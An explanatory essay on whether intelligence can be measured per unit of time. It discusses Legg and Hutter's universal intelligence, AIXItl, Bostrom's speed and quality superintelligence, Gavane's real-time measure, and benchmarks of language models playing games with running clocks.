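# Can intelligence be measured per unit of time?

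## What it means to time a measure of intelligence

A measure of intelligence is a rule that turns the behaviour of a person, an animal or a machine into a score. Most of these rules involve time. An IQ test has a time limit, for example, and a chess player who runs out of time loses. Researchers who want a single definition for every possible system, biological or artificial, disagree about whether time belongs in it. Some leave it out, arguing that a good answer is just as good when it comes late. Others object that a system that needs a century for each decision can hardly count as intelligent, however good its decisions are. Computers make the disagreement hard to avoid, because they differ in speed far more than people do and the same program can run on a fast computer or a slow one.

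Suppose two sealed machines each take one question at a time and print one answer. One replies in a second and is right 30 per cent of the time, while the other takes a week and is right 98 per cent of the time. Which is more intelligent?

Whether a slow, accurate machine should score higher than a fast, less accurate one depends on what the score is for. A mathematician with one conjecture to settle this year would choose the accurate machine, even if it took a week to answer. A driver trying to avoid a cow on the road would be better off with a fast answer that is right 30 per cent of the time.

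*Quality* here means how good a system's answers or decisions are, whatever time they took. *Speed* means how many steps of its own computation a system completes per second of clock time. The one-week machine plainly has the higher quality. It is less plain that the one-second machine has the higher speed, because response time depends on the length of the computation as well:

response time = steps needed for an answer ÷ steps completed per second

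The one-second machine might need only a thousand steps to make its poor guesses, while the one-week machine runs a billion steps every second and uses them all. In a *black-box test*, the examiner sees only the inputs, the outputs and the time between them, not the hardware or the program. The examiner therefore cannot observe how many steps a machine took or how fast it ran them.

A *performance curve* plots quality against the time or computation allowed. For each of the two boxes, the curve stays at zero until the answer comes out, then jumps to 0.30 or 0.98 and stays there. Many real systems have curves that climb gradually. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) suggest that a system that finds a reasonable action quickly and improves it with more time seems more adaptable than one that finds nothing good until a long period has passed.

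The curve also shows how speed can improve quality. On hardware a hundred times faster, a program reaches in one minute the quality that used to take it a hundred. A commenter in *Speed is the new intelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calculated that a person sped up this much would have the equivalent of five hours to think about an IQ-test item with a three-minute limit. Another commenter imagined the same speedup for a dumb person. How much it would help depends on the shape of the curve. Extra speed improves answers under a time limit if quality keeps rising with thought. When the curve is flat, as it is for the one-second machine, extra speed only produces the same wrong answers sooner.

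### Four kinds of score

Both boxes get the same 100 questions, with one attempt at each. An *untimed score* ignores how long the system took, so the one-second machine gets 30 and the one-week machine gets 98. Psychometricians, who design mental tests for people, have a similar idea, which they call a potential test, as opposed to a speed test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that intelligence tests usually count as potential tests, because a dull person seems unable to solve many hard problems even with unlimited time, although most IQ tests set a time limit.

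A *fixed-time score* is the score reached when a set limit expires. With a limit of one hour, the one-second machine has finished with a score of 30, while the one-week machine has printed nothing and has a score of 0. With a limit of 100 weeks, the one-second machine still has 30 and the one-week machine has 98. The one-week machine gains 0.98 points a week on average and takes the lead at the end of week 31, so an examiner can decide which machine wins by choosing the limit.

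A *rate score* rises with the number of answers given per unit of time. If the score is the number of right answers per week and the questions never run out, the one-second machine gets about 181,000, since a week has 604,800 seconds, and the one-week machine gets 0.98 on average. Making the one-week machine infallible would raise its score only to 1, so a rate score can rank fast, weak systems above slow, strong ones.

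A *resource-charged score* is a quality score minus a deduction for the computation, memory, energy or money used. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are arithmetic operations on the kind of numbers computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. If both boxes contain computers running at 10¹² FLOP/s, the one-second machine uses 10¹² FLOP on a question and the one-week machine uses about 6 × 10¹⁷, nearly six factors of ten more. If we deduct 0.05 for every factor of ten above 10¹² FLOP, the one-week machine's score falls from 0.98 to 0.69, still above the other's 0.30. If we deduct 0.15, it falls to 0.11, and the one-second machine ranks higher. The ranking flips at a deduction of about 0.12 per factor of ten, and nothing in the concept of intelligence obviously determines how large the deduction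 should be.

Penalizing computation differs from penalizing time, though. If the one-week machine contains an old computer running at 10⁶ FLOP/s, its week of work comes to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP. That is less than its rival uses in a second, so the one-week machine wins whatever the penalty per FLOP. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), which includes resource use in the performance score, accordingly recommends units of time that depend as little as possible on the hardware, such as the number of processor instructions executed.

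People who agree about all the facts can therefore still rank the same candidates in opposite orders. *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2009) gives the example of four students who spend half an hour on a series of short exercises about one unfamiliar subject. The fourth student answers very fast and at random.

| Student | Exercises done | Right | Share right | Right per hour |
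|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 20 |
| s2 | 42 | 18 | 0.43 | 36 |
| s3 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 8 |
| s4 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.01 | 100 |

Ranked by share of answers right, the order is s3, s1, s2, s4. Ranked by number right, the order reverses, and s4, the random guesser, comes first. The hourly figures give the same order as the totals because everyone had the same half hour. When questions never run out, the number of right answers in a fixed time is the hourly rate multiplied by the length of the test. The 100-question test was different because the one-second machine answered every question in under two minutes and couldn't use the remaining weeks to raise its score.

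### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, worked out an untimed score in full mathematical form. They begin with an informal definition distilled from those of psychologists and other experts: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is whatever it deals with, such as a game or a puzzle, and the two take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent replies with an action, and so on without end. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and a right guess earns a dollar. The formula is

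$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}, \qquad V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

with these symbols:

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which is likewise a rule for the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
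- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *r*ᵢ is the reward on turn *i*. The bold **E** stands for the average over all the ways the interaction might go, so *V* is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
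- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its expected rewards over all environments after weighting.

The weight 2 to the power −*K*(μ) halves with every extra bit in the environment's description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter choose this weighting to express Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. The weighting rewards breadth more than excellence at one task. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, collects a lot of reward in a single environment of small weight and very little anywhere else, so a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward outranks it.

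No computer can calculate *K* exactly, so the formula is a definition and not yet a test. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward.

Only the index *i* in the formula resembles time, and it counts turns. Legg and Hutter do consider early and late rewards, but by "early" they mean on a low-numbered turn. They compare an agent that earns 0.9 on every turn with one that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the totals are 90 and 36, but the explorer catches up at turn 640 and leads from then on. Which agent is better depends on how much early rewards matter. Legg and Hutter address this by capping each environment's total reward at 1, which makes how much early rewards matter part of each environment.

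In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment gives a reward of 2 to the power −*k* on turn *k* if the agent's latest action differs from the one before. The first reward can come on turn 3, so an agent that alternates from the start earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 and so on, which adds up to 1/4. An agent that starts alternating later and earns its first reward on turn 10 gets only 1/512 in total. These totals are the same even if the first agent takes a week for every move and the second takes a microsecond. The measure does favour quick learning in the sense of learning from few turns, which Legg and Hutter call being "data efficient".

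Υ does not depend on elapsed time, because π is a rule from histories to actions and the histories carry no time stamps. If the same program runs on two computers, one a million times slower than the other, π is the same, so Υ is the same. The environment does not change until the next action arrives. A rival definition by W. D. Smith, which Legg and Hutter discuss, treats intelligence as cumulative score "as a function of time", but it measures time in exchanges between agent and examiner, not seconds.

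Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, but they judge such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent faces them anyway and the definition need not mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, they say, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that nobody would rank a rat with human learning and problem-solving abilities above a human because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate quantity, though they consider getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation a key goal of AI research. Hutter later addressed speed in a separate argument.

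Hernández-Orallo and Dowe find it hard to accept that a measure built on interaction ignores computation time. They ask how a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one with the same results, and point out that without a limit on computation, blind exhaustive search might pass for intelligence. This objection has some force against Legg and Hutter, who themselves remark that solving a problem in the very long run by trying a vast number of solutions might not take much intelligence. Their formula penalises trial and error only when each trial uses up a turn, so an agent that runs the same trials internally between turns is not penalised. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence, and do not care whether an agent succeeds by a clever algorithm or by looking up its answers in an impossibly large table.

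Hernández-Orallo and Dowe respond by designing timed and untimed versions of their test. *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* changes how the agent and environment interact, so that the environment can advance at any step of the agent's computation.

### Human-level and human-speed

The difference between FLOP and FLOP/s matters most when people estimate how large a computer human-level AI would need. Dividing the number of FLOP a job requires by the FLOP/s a machine delivers gives the time the job takes on that machine. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses FLOP for the whole training of a model, and FLOP/s or FLOP per token (a short piece of text) for running it. It also warns against comparing a chip's clock rate with the firing rate of neurons and concluding that AI thinks faster than people.

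*Human-level* means able to produce work of human quality, however long that takes. *Human-speed* means able to produce that work in about the time a human takes. Estimates based on the brain tend to combine the two. A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, investigates how much computational power would be enough to match the brain, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), a forum post, asks what it would take to run, not train, an artificial general intelligence as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, based on how many signals cross the brain's synapses each second. Because a count of what the brain does each second includes the brain's pace, the resulting figure is for human quality at human speed.

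Taken at face value, a rate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s implies that an hour of human thought takes 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The post compares its bound with a retail graphics card rated at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which would need about 72 minutes for the same work. (A commenter objects that the card reaches such rates only in dense matrix multiplication, whereas the brain's operations are sparse.) A computer with 10¹² FLOP/s would need 100 hours. If the program fit in its memory, it would eventually give the same answer, so it would be human-level but not human-speed. Such a delay would be tolerable for writing a proof but would make conversation impractical.

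## The case that intelligence has no time dimension

If intelligence has no time dimension, a computer that needs 100 hours for an hour's worth of human thought is as intelligent as a faster one running the same program. Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the universal intelligence formula, set out the main arguments for this view in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He was discussing the technological singularity, a hypothetical runaway acceleration of technology, and wanted to know whether ever-faster computers would also bring ever-greater intelligence.

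Hutter begins with an agent and its environment. Suppose the agent is a chess player, the environment is her opponent, and both start thinking and moving twice as fast. They play the same moves in the same order. Only a clock outside the game could reveal the change, and without one, Hutter says, there is no net effect. He applies the same reasoning to a simulated world in which the inhabitants and their surroundings run faster and faster. The inhabitants couldn't notice. If they could see our world, we would appear to them "slower (but not dumber)". If speed were part of intelligence, every computer upgrade would make the inhabitants more intelligent, even though they still couldn't solve any problem that was beyond them before.

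Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs with the same input-output behaviour is more intelligent, and leaves the question open. Someone who thinks intelligence has no time dimension will answer no. If a programmer rewrites a theorem prover so that it finds every proof in half the time, it still proves the same theorems and fails on the same conjectures. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives both versions the same score.

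Differences in intelligence also seem to involve more than speed. Hutter remarks that humans are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs", and that dogs likewise differ from worms in more than speed, though he admits that nobody can pinpoint what the difference is. This is an intuition, not a measurement, but it is hard to reject. A dog whose brain ran a hundred times as fast would presumably still not understand a bus timetable, because its performance curve levels off too low.

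Speed and intelligence are easiest to separate where perfect play exists. In tic-tac-toe, some strategies never lose, and Hutter points out that nobody can behave more intelligently than that in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe. A faster perfect player is therefore no better than a slower one.

Speed and intelligence are harder to separate in other cases, and Hutter concedes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary" between them. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, which should lead to better decisions. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information before each action, which should also help if it has enough computation to process it. Many AI programs are also anytime algorithms, which give better results the longer they run. On a faster computer, such a program will give different answers by the same deadline, so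 the case of two programs with identical behaviour no longer applies.

Even with this concession, intelligence may have no time dimension, because speed can cause good decisions without being part of what makes them good. Sleep also improves people's decisions, and nobody considers it a dimension of intelligence. The concession does rule out comparing two anytime programs without saying how long each one had.

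### Why a rate needs something that accumulates

The word "dimension" also has a stricter meaning in physics, where speed has the dimensions of distance divided by time. Speed is a sensible quantity because distance accumulates. A car that covers 50 kilometres in one hour and 50 in the next has covered 100. Right answers accumulate in the same way, so "right answers per hour" is a valid rate.

The ability to give good answers doesn't accumulate over time. A mathematician who can prove a certain kind of theorem on both Monday and Tuesday doesn't have twice the ability by Tuesday night. If we divided her ability by the time elapsed, the result would halve between Monday night and Tuesday night even though she hadn't changed. Abilities also don't add up across people the way answers do. Two students who can each solve moderately difficult problems will solve more of them together, but they may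 still fail on every hard one.

Some abilities are rates, which is an obvious objection to the dimensional argument, but others are not. A weightlifter's power is a rate, measured in watts (joules of work per second), because work accumulates. The heaviest weight she can lift is just as much an ability, but it is measured in kilograms, with no unit of time. The hardest problem someone can solve is like her heaviest lift, and the number of problems they solve per hour is like her power. We can't use the dimensional argument to decide which of these "intelligence" ought to mean, but it does show that a score per hour measures output, and that "quality per hour" needs further explanation before it means anything.

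One such explanation is the slope of the performance curve, the quality a system gains with each further minute of thought. This is a rate, but it would be a strange measure of intelligence, because a system that gave perfect answers at once would have a slope of zero from then on.

Intelligence per second also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Hutter imagines a scale on which the perfect chess program has intelligence *I* = 1 and weaker programs have less. He then replaces *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), which keeps the programs in the same order but sends the top of the scale to infinity. Suppose one program reaches 0.9 on the original scale after one second and another reaches 0.99 after two. The first program has more intelligence per second on the original scale (0.9 against 0.495) but less on the new one (10 against 50).

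| | Original scale | Per second | Stretched scale | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Second program | 0.99 | 0.495 | 100 | 50 |

The second program is more intelligent on both scales, but the first has more intelligence per second on the original scale and less on the stretched one. Distance doesn't have this problem, because changing from miles to kilometres multiplies every distance by the same factor and so doesn't change how speeds rank. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but anyone who wants to divide intelligence by time, rather than only rank programs, needs a reason to choose one scale over the other.

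Skill builds up as a system learns, but the efficiency of learning can be measured without reference to time. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, relative to its prior knowledge and experience rather than elapsed time. The paper treats the time a system needs to produce a program for a new task as a separate kind of efficiency, which may matter in specialised applications.

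### Bostrom's fast minds and better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, Effective Altruism Forum). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). Bostrom's third form, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares these ways of being better to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

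The guide suggests that a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times as fast, but that it isn't obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a given factor. Bostrom explains qualitative intelligence by comparing humans with other animals, much as Hutter does with dogs.

But Bostrom doesn't ignore time. His quality superintelligence has to be at least as fast as a human, so a machine that surpassed every human thinker but needed a century for each thought would fit neither definition. In an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he says the scientific community is not a superintelligence, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. He also thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. For example, a fast mind might use its extra time to design a better one. Bostrom therefore supports the claim that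 speed and quality are different, but not the claim that an intelligent system can take any amount of time.

### Brute force and a very large notebook

The hardest objection to leaving time out is that doing so seems to reward stupidity. A beginner could write a chess program that plays perfectly. The program goes through every legal move, every reply to it, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, picking the move with the best outcome for itself on its own turns and assuming that the opponent will pick the move that is worst for it. This procedure is called minimax search. *Efficiency Theory* (2011) describes brute force of this kind as the easiest sort of algorithm to design and notes that understanding it takes very little intelligence.

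A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would play perfectly if it had enough time. If each side has about 30 legal moves at every turn and a game lasts 40 moves each, there are 30⁸⁰, or about 10¹¹⁸, lines of play. A computer that examined a trillion of them per second would need about 10¹⁰⁶ seconds, while fewer than 10¹⁸ have passed since the Big Bang. If the program has to stop early, it plays badly. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) calls a brute-force minimax player with a reasonable time limit "a very poor player". The same program therefore ranks above every grandmaster on an untimed score and below most club players at any realistic time limit.

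Chess is a single game, but the same thing happens at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible universal intelligence. On every turn, it considers all computable environments that fit what has happened so far and gives the simpler ones more weight. It works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because its weights, like the formula's, depend on the uncomputable Kolmogorov complexity.

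The theory of AIXI leaves out computation time, which Hutter illustrates with an encrypted message. The RSA cipher publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the message. Since the public number determines the primes, the deciphering procedure has a very short description, and AIXI would need very little information to learn it, even though factoring the number is extremely slow. Hutter considers the separation of data efficiency from computation time one of the key insights behind the theory. He adds that computation time matters in the real world, so he also constructed a version that a computer could in principle run.

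This version, AIXI*tl*, has three limits: *t* is the number of steps a program may take per turn, *l* is the maximum length of a program in bits, and *l*ₚ is the maximum length of a proof. It works like this:

1. Before the first turn, it generates every possible string of *l*ₚ bits and keeps those that prove that some program never overestimates the reward it will get.
2. It takes the programs that these proofs are about and discards any longer than *l*.
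3. On each turn it runs all the remaining programs for up to *t* steps. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward. If a program hasn't finished in time, its estimate counts as zero.
4. It carries out the action with the highest estimate, receives the next observation, and goes back to step 3.

Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* is at least as intelligent as any program within the limits for which a short enough proof exists, where "intelligent" refers to the size of these reliable reward estimates. The cost is

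$$\text{time per turn} = O(2^{l} \cdot t), \qquad \text{setup time} = O(l_P^{2} \cdot 2^{l_P})$$

where *O*(…) means "at most proportional to, for large values". Doubling the time allowed to each program only doubles the time per turn. A single extra bit of permitted program length also doubles it, so the cost grows exponentially with *l*.

With *l* = 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs to run. At one second each on a single processor, one turn would take 4 × 10²² years. At a thousand bytes, which is still very short for a program, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ programs. The setup usually takes even longer, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. Hutter says that this blind search is inferior to human thinking "only" (his quotation marks) in the computation time it needs, and not in the quality of its outputs.

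The science fiction writer Greg Egan makes a related argument about people in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He starts from Turing completeness, the fact that any computer with a few basic operations can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He says his 1988 Amiga could do almost anything his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something similar holds for minds, and that we could understand whatever aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation told us, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

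If Egan is right, an untimed score might rank any patient human level with any superintelligence. That somebody would first have to supply the superintelligent program is a weak objection, because the instructions for AIXI*tl* are short. Their length grows only with the logarithm of the three limits, so they would take up little of the notebook. A person who followed them would eventually do at least as well as the best program that the limits and proofs allow.

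### Which replies succeed

The most natural objection is that nobody has unlimited time or memory. *Complexity and intelligence* proposes, as the standard of perfect intelligence, a computer with a program of limited length and infinite time to run it, but says this definition may suit only disembodied entities with unlimited time. A short program is useless for a decision if it can't finish before the deadline, whether that is one second or one century away. *Comparison between the two definitions of AI* (2013) notes that if the lifespan in a definition approaches infinity, a program that develops extremely slowly will rank among the cleverest. It measures an artificial brain's time in steps and proposes counting 24 steps as one second of human life.

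Limiting memory rules out a machine that looks up every answer in an enormous table, but not the exhaustive chess player. That program can examine one line of play at a time, storing only the current line and the best result found so far at each point along it. Only a limit on lifespan rules it out, and that is a limit on time. The reply therefore avoids the absurd ranking by giving up the untimed score, so it can't also be a defence of that score.

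Legg and Hutter's formula gives the exhaustive player full credit for moves it could never finish computing, so their argument that every agent faces such limits anyway doesn't justify the untimed score.

Another reply is that a person can execute a program without understanding it. Somebody could follow the instructions in the notebook, move by move, without realising that the symbols stood for chess pieces. Commenters on *Interview with Greg Egan* make several versions of this point. One says that earthworms are also made of neurons, so by Egan's reasoning they should be able to understand us. Another argues that conscious understanding requires holding many relationships in mind at once, which is different from executing a single stream of steps. A third says that intelligence depends more on the program than on the hardware, and compares the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka. On the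 same hardware, Rybka plays about 400 points better on the Elo scale of playing strength, so it would be expected to score roughly ten points out of eleven in a match between them.

An untimed score works against Egan's conclusion that humans are on an equal footing with any other reasoning being, because it measures what a machine does as it is, while Turing completeness concerns what the machine could do with the right program. An Amiga with no disk in the drive scores almost nothing. Similarly, a person who could follow instructions for running AIXI*tl* if given them, but would never think of running it, gets no credit for that ability.

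However, it does not work against brute force. The person, the notebook and the instructions together still play perfect chess, and a score based on behaviour has to include that. Legg and Hutter can't appeal to the missing understanding either, because they don't care how an agent succeeds.

One could also accept the ranking, since exhaustive search does play perfect chess and seems stupid only because it is wasteful. This position is consistent, but it makes the untimed score a measure of what a program would eventually achieve, and the exhaustive chess player would never finish its search in practice. Such a score is a poor guide to which of two existing machines is more intelligent.

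A better reply is that a measure with no time dimension can still have a time limit. A child's height at age ten is measured in centimetres, not centimetres per year, even though the age has to be stated. Similarly, the quality of a system's answers after an hour of thought is still a quality, not a rate. With a one-hour limit, the exhaustive chess player has either no move or a bad one, and a grandmaster beats it easily. This result doesn't require dividing anything by time, so it doesn't affect the dimensional argument.

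Hutter already reasons this way when he introduces AIXI*tl*. The best result he can imagine is an agent that takes at most *t* steps per turn and is at least as intelligent as every other agent with the same limit, though he suspects that no such agent exists. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition based on learning efficiency assumes infinite resources and infinite computation time. Scoring agents at a stated limit also answers this objection, because it assumes neither.

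This reply works, but it gives each system a different score for each time limit, and the order of two systems can change from one limit to another, as it did for the one-second and one-week machines. The objection shows that the time a system takes can matter, but not that intelligence is a rate.

Egan acknowledges one exception, which is that however patient he was, his Amiga could not respond to external events in real time as the iMac could. Hutter's first argument has the same limitation, since it requires agent and environment to speed up or slow down together. It works for chess without a clock, where the opponent can wait for a slow player, but not for avoiding a falling rock.

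## The case that a mind must be judged in real time

Some researchers want to score minds in environments that keep changing while the mind thinks, because a correct decision that comes after the deadline is a failed decision. Someone who decides too late to step out of the way of a falling rock still gets hit. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put this strongly in *ROAR*, writing that in real-time environments "the value of a decision is strictly bounded by its timeliness".

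A good decision can become a bad one if it takes too long. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model playing Snake that chose to turn left, which was safe in the position it had been shown. The model took 824 milliseconds to answer, but the game advanced every 667. By the time the turn took effect, the snake had moved down, and it ran into a deadly decoy.

Much of the theory of artificial agents leaves no room for such failures. *Reinforcement learning* trains agents by rewarding them, and *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* objects that researchers often apply its mathematics as if the world stood still while the agent chose an action. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, express the difference in two formulas, one for tasks that tolerate delay and one for tasks that don't:

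$$r = \sum_t R(a_{t+\Delta_t} \mid c_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r = \sum_t R(a_{t+\Delta_t} \mid \mathcal{E}_{t+\Delta_t})$$

Here *r* is the total reward, *a* is an action, and Δₜ is the time the agent spends choosing it. *c*ₜ stands for what the agent knew when it started thinking, and ℰ for the environment at the moment the action arrives. The left formula scores an action against the situation the agent was thinking about, and the right formula scores it against the situation in which it takes effect. Neither formula subtracts anything for time, so a delay lowers the reward only through the changes that happen during it.

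### Gavane's measure

In *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence*, Vaibhav Gavane builds this idea into a general measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's environment waits for each action, but Gavane's can change at any step of the agent's execution. If an agent needs many steps to choose an action, the situation may change before it acts. The amount of computation an agent needs therefore affects its score without a separate penalty.

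A made-up example shows how this works. A light picks red or green at random every 10 steps. The agent earns a point for each step on which its latest answer matches the light, and it starts working out a new answer whenever the light makes a new pick. If it needs 2 steps, its new answer is right for the remaining 8. During those 2 steps its old answer still stands, and is right half the time, so the agent averages 9 points out of 10. In general, an agent that needs *d* steps, up to 10, averages

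$$(10 - d) + \frac{d}{2} = 10 - \frac{d}{2}$$

An agent that needs 8 steps averages 6 points. One that needs 10 averages 5, which is no better than never looking at the light. If the light waited for each answer, all of them would get full marks.

Gavane shows that, in theory, there are agents whose intelligence on this measure comes as close as you like to the maximum, though this doesn't mean anybody could build them. He also shows that an agent's intelligence depends on its capacity to carry out several computations at once (parallel processing).

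To see why parallel processing matters, suppose two lights change together every 10 steps and recognising each takes 5 steps. A machine with two processors answers both after 5 steps and averages 7.5 points on each, or 15 out of 20. A machine with one processor has to take the lights in turn, so it averages 7.5 on one and 5 on the other, a total of 12.5. On Legg and Hutter's measure the two machines would tie, because one processor can do the work of two if the environment waits.

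Parallel processing can let a slow model act more often, but it doesn't shorten the delay between an observation and the model's response. *Real-time Reinforcement Learning*, from the Canadian research institute Mila, describes running several copies of a slow model with staggered starts. With enough computing power, even a very large model can act at every step of the environment this way. If the model needs 8 steps to choose an action, 8 copies started one step apart will deliver an action at every step, but each action still responds to an observation that is 8 steps old.

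*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) argues that when two machines solve a problem by the same method, such as brute force, finishing sooner on faster hardware doesn't show greater intelligence. It recommends counting interactions instead of physical time. This is a good objection to comparing programs by a real-time score, but a weaker one to comparing complete machines that way, since a program can't avoid a rock without hardware to run on. Gavane's result about parallel processing also makes the score depend on more than the program.

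*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and places the agent inside its environment. The environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits the time and space available to it.

### What happens when the clock keeps running

The best test of how delay affects success would change only the delay. Video games come close to allowing this, because an experimenter can pause them while a language model thinks. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) reports that experimenters typically pause StarCraft II, a strategy game about building armies, while language-model players think. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) describes an earlier environment, TextStarCraft II, in which most of the language models tested beat the game's built-in opponent at level 5 of 10. If the game was paused while they thought, these wins show that the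 models made good decisions, but not that they could make them in time.

*Orak* (2025) compared three models at StarCraft with and without pauses. At the hard level, all three scored zero once the game ran continuously. At the easy level, all three had perfect scores with pauses, but only GPT-4o kept its perfect score without them. GPT-4o-mini did worse even though it was faster, taking 19.6 seconds per step compared with GPT-4o's 27.2.

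Pan and colleagues made a similar comparison across six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. They gave two models the same tasks, instructions and legal moves, and changed only the game's clock and what they told the models about it. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a decision model that scores a list of predefined choices, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types of game when the games were paused, but when they were running it averaged 1.51 on a scale of progress from 0 to 100, while Jev averaged 13.51.

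Other models played the running games too. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Seconds per response | Average score, games running |
|---|---|---|
| StartLux 4B | 0.28 | 12.22 |
| Open-Jev-2B | 0.41 | 1.65 |
| Jev | 0.52 | 13.51 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 | 16.62 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 | 1.51 |

The slow models all did badly, but a fast response didn't guarantee a good score. Open-Jev-2B responded about 46 times as fast as GPT-6.1-sol and scored hardly any better. The model with the best average, 16.62, was slower than several others.

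In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied how long agents had to choose each move in games that involved crossing a busy road, playing Snake, and cooking with a partner. Each game moved on after the agent had produced a set number of tokens, using a default action if the agent hadn't chosen one. Counting tokens keeps hardware differences from affecting the result. At the 0.047 seconds per token that the team measured, the limits ranged from about 3 to 25 minutes per move.

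On tasks of medium difficulty, the average score of a planning agent using DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell from 0.92 at the longest time limit to 0.05 at the shortest, where 1 is the best result in any run. In one game of Snake, the snake kept moving while R1 was thinking, then crashed into a wall because it followed an outdated plan. A reactive agent using DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, kept up at every time limit, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy tasks to 0.15 on hard ones.

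Wen and colleagues then ran both kinds of model in parallel, so the reactive one could read the planner's unfinished reasoning. The combination scored 0.58 at the shortest limit and 0.50 on the hard tasks. The result fits Gavane's point about parallel processing, although running two different models together changes more than the number of processors.

However, a slow model can still win. *OmniGameArena* (2026) describes a test that pauses the game while a model thinks, then lets the same amount of game time pass before carrying out its action. In head-to-head matches, GPT-5.5 took about 16 seconds per decision and the other models took about 4 to 7. GPT-5.5 still had the highest average win rate as Player 1, at 0.60, evidently because its better decisions made up for the delay. GPT-5.4 had the lowest, at 0.07.

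Other experiments make a model faster by changing how it works, so they can't isolate the effect of delay. In *LOLPlay* (2026), GPT-6 Astra played the battle game League of Legends at two levels of reasoning effort. At low effort it responded in 7.47 seconds instead of 16.67, and its success rate rose from 16.7 to 25.0 per cent. The most likely explanation is that it could respond to events more often, about 44 times per episode instead of 27. But the model also reasoned less, which could itself have helped or hurt.

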